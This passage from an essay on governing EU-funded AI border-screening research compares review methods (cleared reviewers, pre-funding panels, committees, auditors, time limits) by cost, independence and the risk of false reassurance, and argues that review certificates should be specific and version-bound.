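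If the reviewers publish only that they "found no unacceptable bias", citizens have nothing specific to question. The reviewers may have considered a difference of three percentage points between groups acceptable, or they may never have looked at the groups separately.

The other methods cover what these reviewers would miss. Before the grant, a panel like Stanford's could have the consortium promise to compare the two groups and set a maximum gap. A standing committee could later ask whether the consortium had kept that promise, and several years on an auditor could check whether border projects in general had kept theirs. Much of this would still work if national experts insisted on keeping the error rates secret, but the citizen would depend far more on the reviewers.

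### Cost, independence and false reassurance

| Method | Main cost | Independence | Risk that a certificate replaces scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report and restricted annex | The authors' time | Weak, because the consortium writes both | High, unless someone else compares them |
| Cleared reviewers | Vetting, fees and secure access | Depends on who appoints and pays them | High if they publish only a conclusion |
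| Review before funding | A few days per proposal | Better if reviewers come from another institution | High, because approval comes before any results |
| Committee with published minutes | Staff and regular meetings | Moderate, because the agency often chooses what to show | Lower, because the public can read the arguments |
| Auditors and parliaments | Long inquiries into a few cases | Strong in law, though governments can dismiss auditors or delay reports | Moderate, because they may check rules and not the science |
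| Time limits | Staff to review and release documents | Needs no reviewer unless someone wants an extension | Low, but the evidence may arrive too late |

METR's assessment gives a rough upper estimate of the cost of a thorough review. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 140 working days. At €600 a day, the fee used earlier for a smaller review, this would cost about €83,000, a little under 2% of iBorderCtrl's grant. The funder could afford that for the riskiest projects and use cheaper methods for the rest. It would be harder to find reviewers and keep them independent, because the same few specialists might advise consortia one year and review them the next.

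The more prestigious the reviewers, the greater the risk that their certificate gives false reassurance. A minister asked about discrimination can point to the certificate, and a journalist may reasonably assume that experts have dealt with the problem. The funder could reduce this risk by requiring every certificate to state what the reviewers were asked, which evidence they read, what the consortium refused to show them, and whether any of them dissented.

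A certificate should also name the software version and expire when that version changes. A reviewer who tested the detector on summer images in 2027 can't vouch for it after the company retrains it on two winters of data from another border.
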